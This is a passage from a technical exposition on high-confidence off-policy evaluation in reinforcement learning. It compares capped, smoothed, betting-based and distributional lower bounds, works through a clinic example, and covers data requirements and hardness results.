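where Ȳ and V are the average and sample variance of the capped values. This exceeds ρ with probability at most δ at every sample size of two or more. The analyst no longer needs to know b at all, which saves the work of finding a limit on the importance weights over a whole trajectory. In his dissertation, Thomas calls the result the collapsed upper tail inequality.

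Adding a third treatment to the clinic example shows how a cap can raise the bound. Suppose the logging policy gave treatment C to one patient in 1,000, and the candidate gives it to one in 20. Both policies would otherwise have given these patients A. A patient who received C has a weight of 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. If C succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the candidate's true average is 0.69. With 1,000 records and no cap, the range of 50 alone lowers the bound by 0.43, and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.03. A cap of 9 lowers the average of the reweighted returns from 0.69 to 0.66, but it raises the bound to 0.39.

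Capping does not help in the original clinic with two treatments, where the value of 9 is not rare. A cap of 5 would reduce the average from 0.68 to 0.40 and the bound from 0.41 to 0.25. Raising the cap by one unit increases the average by roughly the fraction of values above the cap, but it also increases the range term by 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)), which is 0.0086 for 1,000 records. The variance term usually grows too. In the clinic with three treatments, only 0.07 per cent of values are above 9, so a higher cap would lower the bound. With two treatments, 7 per cent of values are above any cap between 1 and 9, so raising the cap to 9 raises the bound.

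The penalty for a higher cap shrinks as the log grows, so the best cap is higher for a larger log. Thomas plotted the bound against c for simulated data with a long upper tail, in logs of 2 to 32,768 values. Setting the cap too low pushed the bound towards zero at any sample size, while setting it too high lowered the bound most in small logs.

### Choosing the cap without using the test data

The theorem requires a cap c that does not depend on the values it caps. If an analyst tried many caps on the same log and kept the highest bound, the choice would favor caps whose bounds were high by chance, and the error rate could exceed δ. The proof also fails if c is computed from the log, because every capped value then depends on all the others, and Maurer and Pontil's inequality needs independent values within a fixed range.

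Thomas and colleagues therefore split the log at random. They use one twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest, m trajectories, to compute the bound. For each possible cap, they calculate what the bound would probably be on the larger part:

Ȳ − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)) − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / m )

Here Ȳ and V come from the smaller part, but m is the size of the larger one. The method picks the cap with the highest predicted bound, then applies the theorem to the larger part alone. It uses only caps of 1 or more, because the true average lies between 0 and 1.

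A poor choice of cap makes the bound lower than necessary, but still valid. One twentieth of the clinic's 1,000 records is 50 patients, and there is about a 3 per cent chance that none of them is a success with B. In that case, the method would choose the lowest permitted cap, 1, and the bound from the other 950 patients would be about 0.09, so the clinic would reject the candidate.

Setting records aside to choose the cap also lowers the bound. If the method finds the right cap of 9, the bound from the remaining 950 records is 0.40 instead of 0.41. Thomas later raised the share set aside from one twentieth to one fifth, which would lower the clinic's bound to 0.36. He reasoned that one fifth was enough to choose the cap well and that the method could waste at most 20 per cent of the data.

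Thomas and colleagues describe their way of choosing c as ad hoc and suggest that a better method would decide from the data how many trajectories to use for it. Thomas proposes adding trajectories to the smaller part one at a time until the improvement in c no longer justifies taking another from the larger part, but he left that problem unsolved. The prediction formula is also imperfect, since a sample standard deviation is a biased estimate of the true one. These weaknesses affect how high the bound is but not its error rate.

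For their intervals on advertising logs, Bottou and colleagues used the fifth-largest weight in the log as the limit and set any weight at or above it to zero. In every experiment on Thomas's grid problem, his capped bound was higher than theirs, although his is strict and theirs is only approximate. He used ordinary importance sampling with both to make the comparison fair. He thought the advantage came from his choice of limit, but noted that it might also come from keeping part of each large value instead of discarding it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still gives the capped empirical Bernstein bound as its representative example of high-confidence evaluation, on the condition that the analyst fixes the cap independently of the evaluation data.

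### The mountain-car comparison

Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds on the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, whose reweighted returns averaged 0.191. The 95 per cent lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation theorem | 0.154 | The cap and the variance of the capped values |
| Anderson | 0.055 | The largest observed values |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | The largest possible value, divided by n |
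| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | The largest possible value, divided by √n |

The last two bounds are no better than the trivial bound of 0. Because the largest possible value is over a billion, even the empirical Bernstein bound would need tens of billions of trajectories to rise above 0.

Anderson's bound does not depend on the billion, but it discards the largest values in the sample. With 100,000 trajectories, ε is about 0.0043, so the method replaces the 430 largest values with zeros. The average falls from 0.191 to 0.055, which means these 430 trajectories supplied about 70 per cent of the estimate.

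The truncation theorem keeps most of the contribution from trajectories in the upper tail, because the best cap was about 100 and each trajectory could still count for up to that much. At that cap, the range term accounts for only about 0.009 of the 0.037 gap between the average and the bound. The rest comes from the variance and the small loss from capping.

This is one problem with one pair of policies, but Thomas found a similar ranking in his dissertation. In the grid problem, Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound never rose above zero. Neither did a bound based on the median of several group averages, which statisticians developed for heavy-tailed data. That bound requires the variance, and estimating the variance from the log makes the bound depend on the range again. The truncation theorem gave the highest strict bound in almost every case. Anderson's was sometimes higher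 with few trajectories, when both were too low to be of much use. An analyst can compute both at δ/2 and take the higher, and the error rate is still at most δ.

Even the best of these strict bounds is conservative. Thomas simulated data with a long upper tail and computed 95 per cent lower bounds from samples of 5 to 2,000 values. In a million trials, neither Anderson's bound nor the capped one ever exceeded the true mean, although the guarantee allowed this in 5 per cent of trials.

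### Logs from several policies

Organisations often change their policy while collecting data, so a log may contain trajectories from several logging policies. The candidate's importance weights depend on which policy logged the trajectory, so the reweighted returns have different distributions and ranges. With full support, they all have the same expected value, the candidate's performance. Anderson's bound requires identically distributed values, so it does not apply to such a log.

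The empirical Bernstein bound applies, but it uses one range for all the values, which has to be the largest. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, one of which can be as large as 100 while the others can be at most 0.1. At δ = 0.05, the range term alone contributes 8.7 to the margin, whereas the whole margin is 1.2 under Hoeffding's inequality, which allows each value its own range.

The full version of the truncation theorem gives each trajectory its own cap cᵢ. The analyst divides each capped value by its cap, so that Zᵢ = Yᵢ / cᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. The expected value of Zᵢ is at most ρ / cᵢ, and the expected value of the average Z̄ is therefore at most ρ times the average of 1 / cᵢ. Applying the empirical Bernstein bound to the Z values and dividing by that average gives a lower bound on ρ:

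[ Z̄ − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n ) ] / (average of 1 / cᵢ)

where V is now the sample variance of the Z values. If all the caps are equal, this reduces to the formula for a single cap.

Suppose 500 of the clinic's 1,000 records come from the original logging policy and 500 from a policy that chooses A and B with equal probability. In the second group, a success with B counts 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 instead of 9. A single cap of 9 for all records gives a bound of about 0.455. Using caps of 9 for the first group and 1.8 for the second raises the bound to 0.55, and the clinic accepts the candidate.

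The bound improves because dividing by cᵢ makes each record in the second group count five times as much as one in the first. The second group's reweighted returns vary much less, so they give a more precise estimate of the candidate's performance. The clinic would get almost the same bound from that group's 500 records alone.

In their application, Thomas and colleagues used one cap for all trajectories because this simplified the search for a good value. They chose the cap using one twentieth of each logging policy's trajectories, so that this part of the log and the rest had the same mixture of policies.

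## Later strict bounds, and bounds on more than the average

The 2015 truncation theorem needs a cap, and the analyst has to set aside part of the log to choose it. Later strict bounds limit the influence of large reweighted returns in other ways. Researchers developed most of them for contextual bandits, where each record is a single decision, but several also work on sequences of decisions.

### Smoothing instead of capping

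Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each reweighted return X with

ln(1 + λX) / λ

where λ is a small positive number. Small values hardly change, while large ones shrink a great deal. In their comparison of bounds they set λ to 1/√n, which is about 0.032 for 1,000 records. At that setting a value of 9 counts as 7.9 and a value of 316 counts as 76. Even 2.5 billion, the largest possible value in the mountain-car problem, would count as only about 575.

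If S is the average of the smoothed values, the lower bound is

[ exp( λS − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ] / λ

The proof uses Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative random quantity has probability at most δ of reaching 1/δ times its expected value. The expected value of 1 + λX is at most 1 + λρ, where ρ is the candidate's true average. Since the records are independent, the product of the n factors 1 + λX has an expected value of at most (1 + λρ)ⁿ. The product is therefore at most (1 + λρ)ⁿ / δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and solving for ρ gives the bound.

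The formula uses neither the largest possible value nor the sample variance. It requires independent records, non-negative returns and a λ that the analyst fixes without looking at the log. λ = 1/√n depends only on the number of records, so the analyst doesn't have to set aside data to choose it.

In the two-treatment clinic with 1,000 typical records, the smoothed bound is 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the empirical Bernstein bound. The clinic would accept the candidate at about 1,100 records instead of 2,400. Adding the rare treatment C, whose successes count 50, barely changes the smoothed bound, which is still 0.51. The empirical Bernstein bound is then 0.03 without a cap and 0.39 with a cap of 9.

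Smoothing lowers the clinic's average from 0.68 to 0.60 before any allowance for chance. A smaller λ would lower the average less but increase the allowance, which is roughly ln(1/δ)/(λn). The best λ depends on how spread out the reweighted returns are, which the analyst does not know in advance.

### Betting against a value

Another way to derive a lower bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the candidate's true average is higher than some value v. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each record multiplies it by

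1 + b × (X − v)

where b is the size of the bet, at least 0 and less than 1/v. The gambler may change b from one record to the next but must choose it before seeing the record. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, brought this idea to logged decisions. The argument takes three steps:

- If v is the true average, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.
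- The wealth cannot become negative, because X is at least 0 and b is less than 1/v.
- Ville's inequality says that a non-negative process that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

The analyst therefore rejects any v against which the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05, and takes the smallest remaining v as the lower bound.

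Suppose the clinic tests v = 0.52, the current policy's performance, with a constant bet of 0.03. A success with B multiplies the wealth by 1.254, a success with A by 0.988 and a failure by 0.984. In a typical log the wealth grows by about 0.28 per cent per patient, reaching about 16 after 1,000 patients and 20 after about 1,080. The clinic can then conclude that the candidate is better.

Any betting rule that obeys these conditions gives a strict bound, but a poor rule gives a low one. The logarithmic bound corresponds to the rule b = λ/(1 + λv), which turns each multiplier into (1 + λX)/(1 + λv). The wealth then reaches 1/δ for exactly those values of v that are no higher than the smoothed bound. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are also special cases of betting. *Estimating means of bounded random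 variables by betting* (2020) reports that, for ordinary averages of numbers between 0 and 1, betting intervals were tighter than those from the other methods on simulated data with a small variance and a skewed distribution, because they adapt to both.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

An ordinary lower bound holds at one sample size that the analyst chose in advance. If the result is disappointing, and the analyst collects more data and recalculates, the overall error rate can exceed δ. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. Writing Bₙ for the bound after n records, the two guarantees are

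ordinary bound: for each n, Pr( ρ ≥ Bₙ ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: Pr( ρ ≥ Bₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ

Betting gives the stronger guarantee without any changes to the method, because Ville's inequality applies to the whole history of the gambler's wealth. The clinic can recalculate its bound after every patient and stop as soon as the bound reaches the threshold. It can also keep the highest bound so far, even if later records would lower it. The smoothed bound has the same property if λ stays fixed as the log grows.

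Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences for what they call gated deployment. The current policy keeps running while the analyst tracks a lower bound on how much better the candidate performs, and the candidate takes over once that bound is above zero. They tested this on recognising handwritten digits, where the candidate's success rate was about 0.17 higher. At δ = 0.01, the bound crossed zero after an average of 657 records over five runs. An A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed 440 records, 220 from each policy. Gated deployment was slower here, but the A/B test would have used the candidate for 220 decisions even if it had been worse.

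Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extend the method to logging policies that change in response to earlier outcomes, as happens when a learning algorithm makes the decisions. Each weight uses the logging probabilities at the time of the decision. The weights can have an unknown upper bound or none at all, as long as each weight is finite. The paper also gives confidence sequences for a candidate policy whose average performance drifts over time.

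In the same paper, Waudby-Smith and colleagues also use a reward model in a strict bound. Doubly robust scores can be extremely negative, which could push the gambler's wealth below zero. They therefore limit the model's prediction for each action to k/w, where w is the action's importance weight and k is a number the analyst chooses. No score can then be lower than −k, and the wealth stays above zero as long as the bet is below 1/(v + k). Setting k to 0 gives ordinary reweighting. In simulations where rewards were easy to predict, a larger k gave narrower intervals in large logs but wider ones in small logs.

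### Using the fact that weights average 1

Under full support, the expected importance weight is 1. If the average weight in a log is well above 1, the log probably contains too many heavily weighted records, and a bound can account for this.

*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) does so by considering all the probability distributions of weights and rewards in which the mean weight is 1. For each possible performance v, it finds the distribution with that performance that makes the log most likely. Write L(v) for this likelihood and L_max for the highest likelihood at any v. The two-sided 95 per cent interval contains every v for which

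2 × ln( L_max / L(v) ) ≤ 3.84

The figure 3.84 comes from large-sample theory, so the bound is approximate. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) tested the bound on simulated logs of 10,000 records. The lower bound was very close to the true value on average, but when they set a small error rate, it exceeded the true value more often than that rate allowed.

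Karampatziakis and colleagues made the idea strict by letting the gambler bet on the weights too. Each record then multiplies the wealth by

1 + b₁ × (w − 1) + b₂ × (wr − v)

where w is the weight and r the reward. They tested both versions on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records. With the extra bet, the error rate approached the intended 5 per cent from below. Without it, the intervals were more conservative than necessary.

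The extra bet requires full support and an upper limit on the weights. Without full support, the expected weight is below 1, so a gambler who bets on low weights makes money even when v is correct, and the bound can be too high. Betting only on wr − v keeps ordinary importance sampling's protection against missing support.

Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the self-normalised estimate itself, which divides by the sum of the weights. With x = ln(2/δ), their lower bound is

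B × (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

ε = √( 2(V + U) × (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) )

with any negative result replaced by 0. V measures how much the estimate depends on individual records. For record k, take its share of the total weight, add the share it would have if its action were drawn again from the logging policy, and square the sum. V is the total of the expected squares over all records, and U is the expected value of V. The factor B is at most 1 and corrects for the estimator's bias, which increases as the two policies diverge. The last term allows for chance in which situations the log contains. The analyst calculates V, U and B by repeatedly simulating the logging policy's choices in the recorded situations, so the logging policy has to be available for any situation and action.

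The theorem applies to single decisions in which exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Sorting images into categories meets this condition, but the clinic example does not, because a patient might recover under either treatment. A later version of the paper corrects a mistake in the proof of the bias correction, with no change to the experimental results.

### How much tighter the newer bounds are

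These papers mostly test their methods on simulated logs made from classification datasets. Each item is a situation, each possible label is an action, and the reward depends on whether the chosen label is right. Sakhi and colleagues compared several bounds on the kropt dataset. The table shows how far each bound was from the candidate's true performance, as a percentage of that performance.

| Records | Self-normalised | Empirical Bernstein with capped weights | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
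|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 37% | 36% |
| 1,024 | 79% | 55% | 23% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 12% |
| 16,384 | 26% | 14% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Sakhi and colleagues prove that, for the same λ, their smoothing bound is always at least as tight as the bound from implicit exploration, which adds a small constant to each logging probability before dividing by it. For a candidate with a true average of 0.8 and 16,384 records, the figures correspond to a lower bound of about 0.77 from smoothing and 0.69 from the capped empirical Bernstein bound. The capped method is related to the truncation theorem, but it caps the weight rather than the reweighted return. Smoothing also gave the tightest bound across about 500 combinations of dataset, policies and noise.

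The poor result for the self-normalised bound is surprising, because Kuzborskij and colleagues found it the best of the bounds they compared. In one of their simulations, they used each lower bound to choose among three policies, one of them ideal. With 5,000 records, the policies chosen by the self-normalised bound had an average reward of 1.00, against 0.71 for an empirical Bernstein bound on stabilised weights. The results probably disagree because the competing bounds included a separate allowance for chance in the situations, which a direct bound on reweighted returns does not need. The formula for ε is also conservative. With the clinic's weights and 1,000 records, ε would be about 0.54 and the bound only about 0.09, even if the condition on rewards held.

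*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer strict bound that removes the need to choose λ or b. The gambler divides the initial wealth among all possible constant bets and lets each share grow separately. The total is then at least the wealth from the best constant bet in hindsight, divided by √(π(n + 1)), where π is 3.14159…. For 1,000 records the divisor is about 56, so the best bet's wealth has to reach about 1,100 instead of 20 before the analyst can reject a value.

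In the clinic example, this gives a bound of about 0.44, which is higher than the empirical Bernstein bound. Smoothing gives an even higher bound, 0.51, because λ = 1/√n happens to suit the clinic's data. It suits other data less well. If the clinic used its log of 1,000 patients to bound the average of the logging policy, which is 0.52, every weight would be 1. Smoothing with the same λ would then give 0.42, while the method of Ryu and colleagues would give 0.46.

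Ryu and colleagues prove that the distance between their bound and the true average shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the reweighted rewards, even if the weights have no upper limit. Earlier results depended on the average squared value, which is larger. But the constants in the proof are too large for the guarantee to be informative in small samples. For the clinic's 1,000 records, the theorem guarantees only that the distance is below about 1.6.

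Ryu and colleagues used three lower bounds to choose among 48 policies and measured how much the chosen policy improved on a baseline, with three datasets and three sample sizes. The experiment does not show how much tighter the new bound is in practice. The new method had the highest average improvement in five of the nine cases, while smoothing and empirical Bernstein each did so in two. They report that in the other four cases the new method was statistically indistinguishable from the best. With the smallest sample of one dataset, the improvements were 44 per cent for the new method, 41 for empirical Bernstein and 35 for smoothing. With all the data from the same dataset, they were 4.0, 3.8 and 3.0.

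The 2024 and 2025 papers therefore have no common benchmark for tightness. One measures how far the bound is from the true value, and the other measures how good the chosen policy is. These measures can disagree, because a bound can be far too low for every candidate policy and still rank the policies correctly.

### From single decisions to sequences

Kuzborskij and colleagues restrict their theorem to single decisions and describe the extension to sequences as a challenge for future work. Sakhi and colleagues also treat only single decisions and expect the general case to need new inequalities. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) covers only single decisions too. "Sequential" in its title means that the decisions arrive in successive batches, with the policy retrained on all past data after each batch.

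The short proof of the smoothed bound requires only independent, non-negative values whose expected value is at most ρ. The reweighted returns of whole trajectories meet these conditions if the trajectories are independent, so the analyst can treat each trajectory as one record. The analyst can do the same with the bets on X − v and with the method of Ryu and colleagues, which works for any non-negative random variable. In each case the error rate is at most δ for trajectories of any length, but the rare, huge weights of long trajectories still lower the bound.

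### Bounding the whole distribution of returns

All the bounds so far apply to a policy's average return. A hospital may also care about the variance, the median or the outcomes of its worst-affected patients. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) provides bounds for all of these at once, from logs of single decisions or sequences of them. Its starting point is that multiplying returns by their weights corrects only the mean. The clinic's reweighted returns, for example, include many 9s, although no patient can score more than 1 under any policy.

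To recover the distribution, the analyst leaves the returns as they are and reweights events. The probability that the candidate's return is at least x is the expected value of

w × (1 if the return is at least x, otherwise 0)

which is non-negative, so any of the strict bounds that accept reweighted returns also apply to it. The analyst can choose several values of x, compute a lower bound for each and divide δ among them so that they all hold together. Between two chosen values, the bound for the higher one applies, because a return that is at least 0.8 is also at least 0.7. Together these bounds limit how bad the distribution of returns can be. As with Anderson's bound, the analyst then finds the worst value of the mean, the median or any other quantity among all the distributions that remain possible.

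Suppose that under the current policy 5 per cent of patients score 0.40 and the rest score 0.70, for an average of 0.685. Under the candidate, 5 per cent score 0.10 and the rest score 0.80, for an average of 0.765. The average rises, but the score of the worst 5 per cent falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

Now suppose the log shows, with 95 per cent confidence for both statements together, that at least 98 per cent of patients under the candidate would score 0.10 or more and at least 93 per cent would score 0.80 or more. In the worst distribution that fits these limits, 2 per cent score 0, 5 per cent score 0.10 and 93 per cent score 0.80. The lower bounds are then:

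mean: 0.02 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.749

average of the worst 5 per cent: (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.10) / 0.05 = 0.06

The candidate passes a test on the mean, since 0.749 is above 0.685. It fails a test that requires the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), to be at least as high as it is now, since 0.06 is far below 0.40. The same limits give a lower bound of 0.80 on the median and 0.10 on the fifth percentile. Limiting the variance also requires upper bounds on the probabilities of high returns.

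The tail bound is proportionally much further from the true value because it depends heavily on small probabilities. The logged data are consistent with 2 per cent of patients being at 0. Placing them there lowers the mean by only 0.002, but it lowers the average of the worst 5 per cent by 0.04.

The analyst should put a lower bound on the probability of good outcomes rather than estimate the probability of bad outcomes directly. Without full support, the direct estimate would be too low, as it was for the clinic's failure rate, but the lower bound would still be valid.

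*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* reports that its bounds on the whole distribution often nearly matched or beat earlier ones designed for the mean or the variance, so a user who wants only the mean may lose little by using them. It also offers a bootstrap version, which resamples the log many times and is often much tighter but only approximate. For single decisions, Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a strict version that holds for every quantile and every sample size at once, so a hospital could monitor the candidate's worst outcomes as well as its average while the log is still growing.

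## How much data the guarantee needs

A candidate passes when the margin that a bound subtracts for chance is smaller than the gap between the candidate's true average and the threshold. The margin is roughly a fixed multiple of the standard error, which is σ/√n if σ² is the variance of one reweighted return. Setting the margin equal to the gap and solving for n gives a rule of thumb:

records needed ≈ k × σ² / gap²

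The factor k depends on δ and the type of bound. The large-sample formula subtracts 1.645 standard errors at δ = 0.05, so its k is 1.645², or about 2.7. For Bennett's inequality, k is 2 ln(1/δ), or about 6.0, before adding the term for the range.

In the clinic, σ² is 5.2 and the gap is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, so the large-sample formula requires about 550 patients. Among the strict bounds, smoothing needed about 1,100 patients, empirical Bernstein about 2,400 and Hoeffding about 4,700. A trial of the candidate, with a variance of 0.22, would need only 23.

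All these figures assume a log whose frequencies match the true ones. About half of logs will be less favourable, so a clinic with 550 patients has only an even chance of accepting the better treatment policy. For an 80 per cent chance, k rises to (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.2, and the clinic needs about 1,260 patients.

Halving the gap quadruples the data needed. With a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.52, the clinic would need about 2,200 patients instead of 550. Raising the confidence requires much less additional data, because the strict bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies 2 ln(1/δ) by 2.3. Steier finds the same dependence on accuracy and confidence in nearly every guarantee for learning a policy.

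An analyst planning a study does not yet know σ². But returns are at most 1, so σ² is at most the average of the squared weights, which depends only on the two policies and the situations they meet. In the clinic this average is

0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.1

Using it in place of σ² gives a cautious estimate of about 860 patients and requires no outcome data. The analyst can set the gap to the smallest improvement that would justify changing the policy.

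### Effective sample size

The mean squared weight also gives a quick measure of how informative a log is about a particular candidate. The effective sample size is

n / (mean squared weight)

or, calculated from the weights in an actual log,

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

The effective sample size is approximately the number of trajectories from the candidate policy that would be as informative as the weighted log. For the clinic's 1,000 patients, it is 1,000 / 8.1, or about 123.

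This approximation suits the weighted estimator, whose variance in large logs is 7.8 times that of a trial. Ordinary importance sampling has 24 times the variance of a trial, so with that estimator the 1,000 patients give only about as much precision as 42 patients in a trial.

The mean squared weight cannot exceed the largest possible weight, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out. Each squared weight is at most the largest weight times the weight itself, and the weights average 1 under full support. So if no weight can exceed 9, the effective sample size is at least about a ninth of the log's size.

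The effective sample size calculated from the log can be far too high, because the calculation misses large weights that don't appear in the log. If all ten patients in a small log received A, their weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 10, although the log contains no information about B. This can happen with larger samples too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* estimated the variance of the weights from 100,000 simulated trajectories and got a lower value for 64 decisions than for 32, although the true variance cannot be lower. The trajectories responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample. It is better to calculate the mean squared weight from the policies when possible.

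### What happens over many decisions

Suppose the clinic makes the same choice between A and B several times for each patient, with the same probabilities each time. The weights multiply, and so do their mean squares. If the logging policy chooses B with probability q and the candidate with probability p, each decision multiplies the mean squared weight by

1 + (p − q)² / (q × (1 − q))

With q = 0.1, this factor is 8.1 for a candidate that chooses B 90 per cent of the time and 1.11 for one that chooses it 20 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect for a log of 100,000 trajectories.

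| Decisions | Mean squared weight, B from 10% to 90% | Effective sample size | Mean squared weight, B from 10% to 20% | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 12,300 | 1.11 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 66 | 1,500 | 1.23 | 81,000 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 3 | 1.7 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 billion | below 0.001 | 2.9 | 35,000 |
| 20 | 1.5 billion billion | practically 0 | 8.2 | 12,200 |

For the larger change, 93 per cent of the candidate's ten-decision trajectories include B at least eight times. The logging policy produces such a trajectory about four times in ten million, so a log of 100,000 trajectories will probably contain none.

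We can also turn the calculation round and ask how far a candidate may move from the logging policy if the effective sample size is to stay at a tenth of the log:

| Decisions | Highest probability of B, when the logging policy uses 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 11% |

For long horizons, the permitted change shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so with a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted change is about a tenth as large.

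Logs can therefore be enough to certify a policy that makes small changes to many decisions, or large changes to one or two. Those one or two can be part of a long sequence, since the ratios for unchanged decisions are 1. Logs are not enough to certify a policy that makes a large change to every decision in a long sequence, at least when the method reweights whole trajectories.

Mixing a candidate with the logging policy can reduce the data needed to certify it. Jiang and Li built their test candidates this way and note that a larger share of the logging policy makes evaluation easier but the candidate more conservative. If the clinic's candidate follows the logging policy three quarters of the time, it chooses B with probability 0.3, and the mean squared weight after ten decisions is about 40 instead of 1.2 billion. However, the improvement is also only a quarter as large, so by the rule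 of thumb it takes 16 times as many records to certify at the same variance. Over ten decisions, the reduction in the mean squared weight far outweighs this increase. For a single decision, the mixture needs more patients than the full change, about 1,000 instead of 550.

### Limits on every method

The numbers so far apply to estimators that reweight trajectories, and a different method might need less data. To find out how much less, theorists look for pairs of environments that produce nearly the same logs but give the candidate policy different true averages.

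Suppose the candidate's average is 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. A valid 95 per cent lower bound can exceed 0.25 in at most 5 per cent of the logs from the worse environment. If the better environment produces almost the same logs, any such bound can only rarely exceed 0.25 there too.

For single decisions, Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on the worst-case error of even the best estimator. They assume a finite set of actions, a known logging policy, average rewards between 0 and a known maximum, and known limits on the variance of each action's reward. If the maximum is 1, the worst-case mean squared error is at least a quarter of the larger of these two quantities:

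c² × Pr(the log contains none of the chosen actions)

V₁ / n, where V₁ = Σ [candidate(a)² / logging(a)] × variance of the reward for a

The first limit applies to any set of actions, with c as the candidate's total probability of choosing one of them. In the clinic with ten patients, the probability that no one in the log received B is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The limit is then ¼ × 0.9² × 0.35 = 0.071, so no estimator can guarantee a typical error below the square root of that, about 0.27.

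The second quantity dominates in larger logs, where the factor of a quarter also disappears. V₁ is 1.7 in the clinic, the same as the doubly robust estimator's variance with a perfect model. A much simpler estimator averages the observed rewards for each action and weights these averages by the candidate's probabilities. Li and colleagues show that it also reaches this variance in large logs. By the large-sample formula, using it would reduce the clinic's requirement from 550 patients to about 180, and no other estimator could do much better without further assumptions.

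For sequences, Jiang and Li prove that the variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is at least

Σ expected value of [ (product of the ratios so far)² × variance of what happens next ]

with one term for each step. "What happens next" means the change in the candidate's expected return when the next observation arrives. Suppose the outcome after ten decisions between A and B is still partly a matter of chance, with a variance of 0.2 whatever the decisions were. The last term alone is then 0.2 × 1.2 billion, or about 250 million, and even a standard error of 0.1 would require 25 billion trajectories.

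The doubly robust estimator with a perfect model achieves this limit, so the difficulty does not come from a poor choice of estimator. But the theorem covers only unbiased estimators. A biased one can have variance below the limit, even zero if it always gives the same number. The theorem also treats every distinct history as a new situation, as if nothing learned after one history applied to another.

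Jiang and Li chose this second assumption deliberately. Knowing more about the structure of the problem makes evaluation easier, but in their view every assumption added at the evaluation stage makes the result less credible. This extra knowledge can help a great deal. If the recorded situation includes everything that affects what happens next, the analyst can weight each situation by how often the two policies reach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the error then grows only polynomially with the horizon, which means no faster than a fixed power of it.

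The recorded situation often leaves something out, and Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs an example where this makes evaluation exponentially hard. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular corridor. The agent receives a final reward of 1 with probability 0.75 in one corridor and 0.25 in the other. The analyst doesn't know which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The candidate policy always continues, so its value depends entirely on which corridor that is, but once an agent passes through a gate, its final reward gives no evidence about this.

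The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step and visits both corridors often, but its choices depend on which gate it used last. With 24 steps, only about one trajectory in 22,000 avoids the gates and carries any information about the candidate. For a 90 per cent chance of success, even the best possible estimator, given full details of the two possible environments but not which one is real, needs 43 trajectories at 4 steps and 143,982 at 24. Seven runs of the candidate itself would be enough at either length.

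The same problem limits valid lower bounds. A log of 1,000 trajectories, each 24 steps long, has about a 4 per cent chance of containing even one informative trajectory. A 95 per cent lower bound can therefore exceed 0.25 in the better environment less than 10 per cent of the time, although the candidate policy's true average there is 0.75.

Even a good description of the situations may not let the analyst generalise from the logged ones to the rest. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows this for situations and actions described by d numbers, called features. The paper assumes that for every policy, the expected future reward is exactly a weighted sum of these features, and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. The data are separate steps rather than whole trajectories. Even with such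 favourable features and coverage, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to evaluate a policy over H decisions.

In this example, each step has d/2 ordinary situations, where d is the number of features, and one special situation. The data cover the ordinary situations but never the special one, which is where the agent starts. The features imply that the special situation is worth √(d/2) times as much as an ordinary one, so the analyst can infer its value, but any error grows by the same factor at every step. With 20 features and ten decisions, a starting value of 1 corresponds to an average reward of 0.00001 in the ordinary situations at the end. Each reward there is +1 or −1, so distinguishing this average from zero takes on the order of 10 billion records. Choosing better data does not solve the problem in general, because *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement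 Learning* (2024) cites a similar exponential limit that holds for any distribution of the data.

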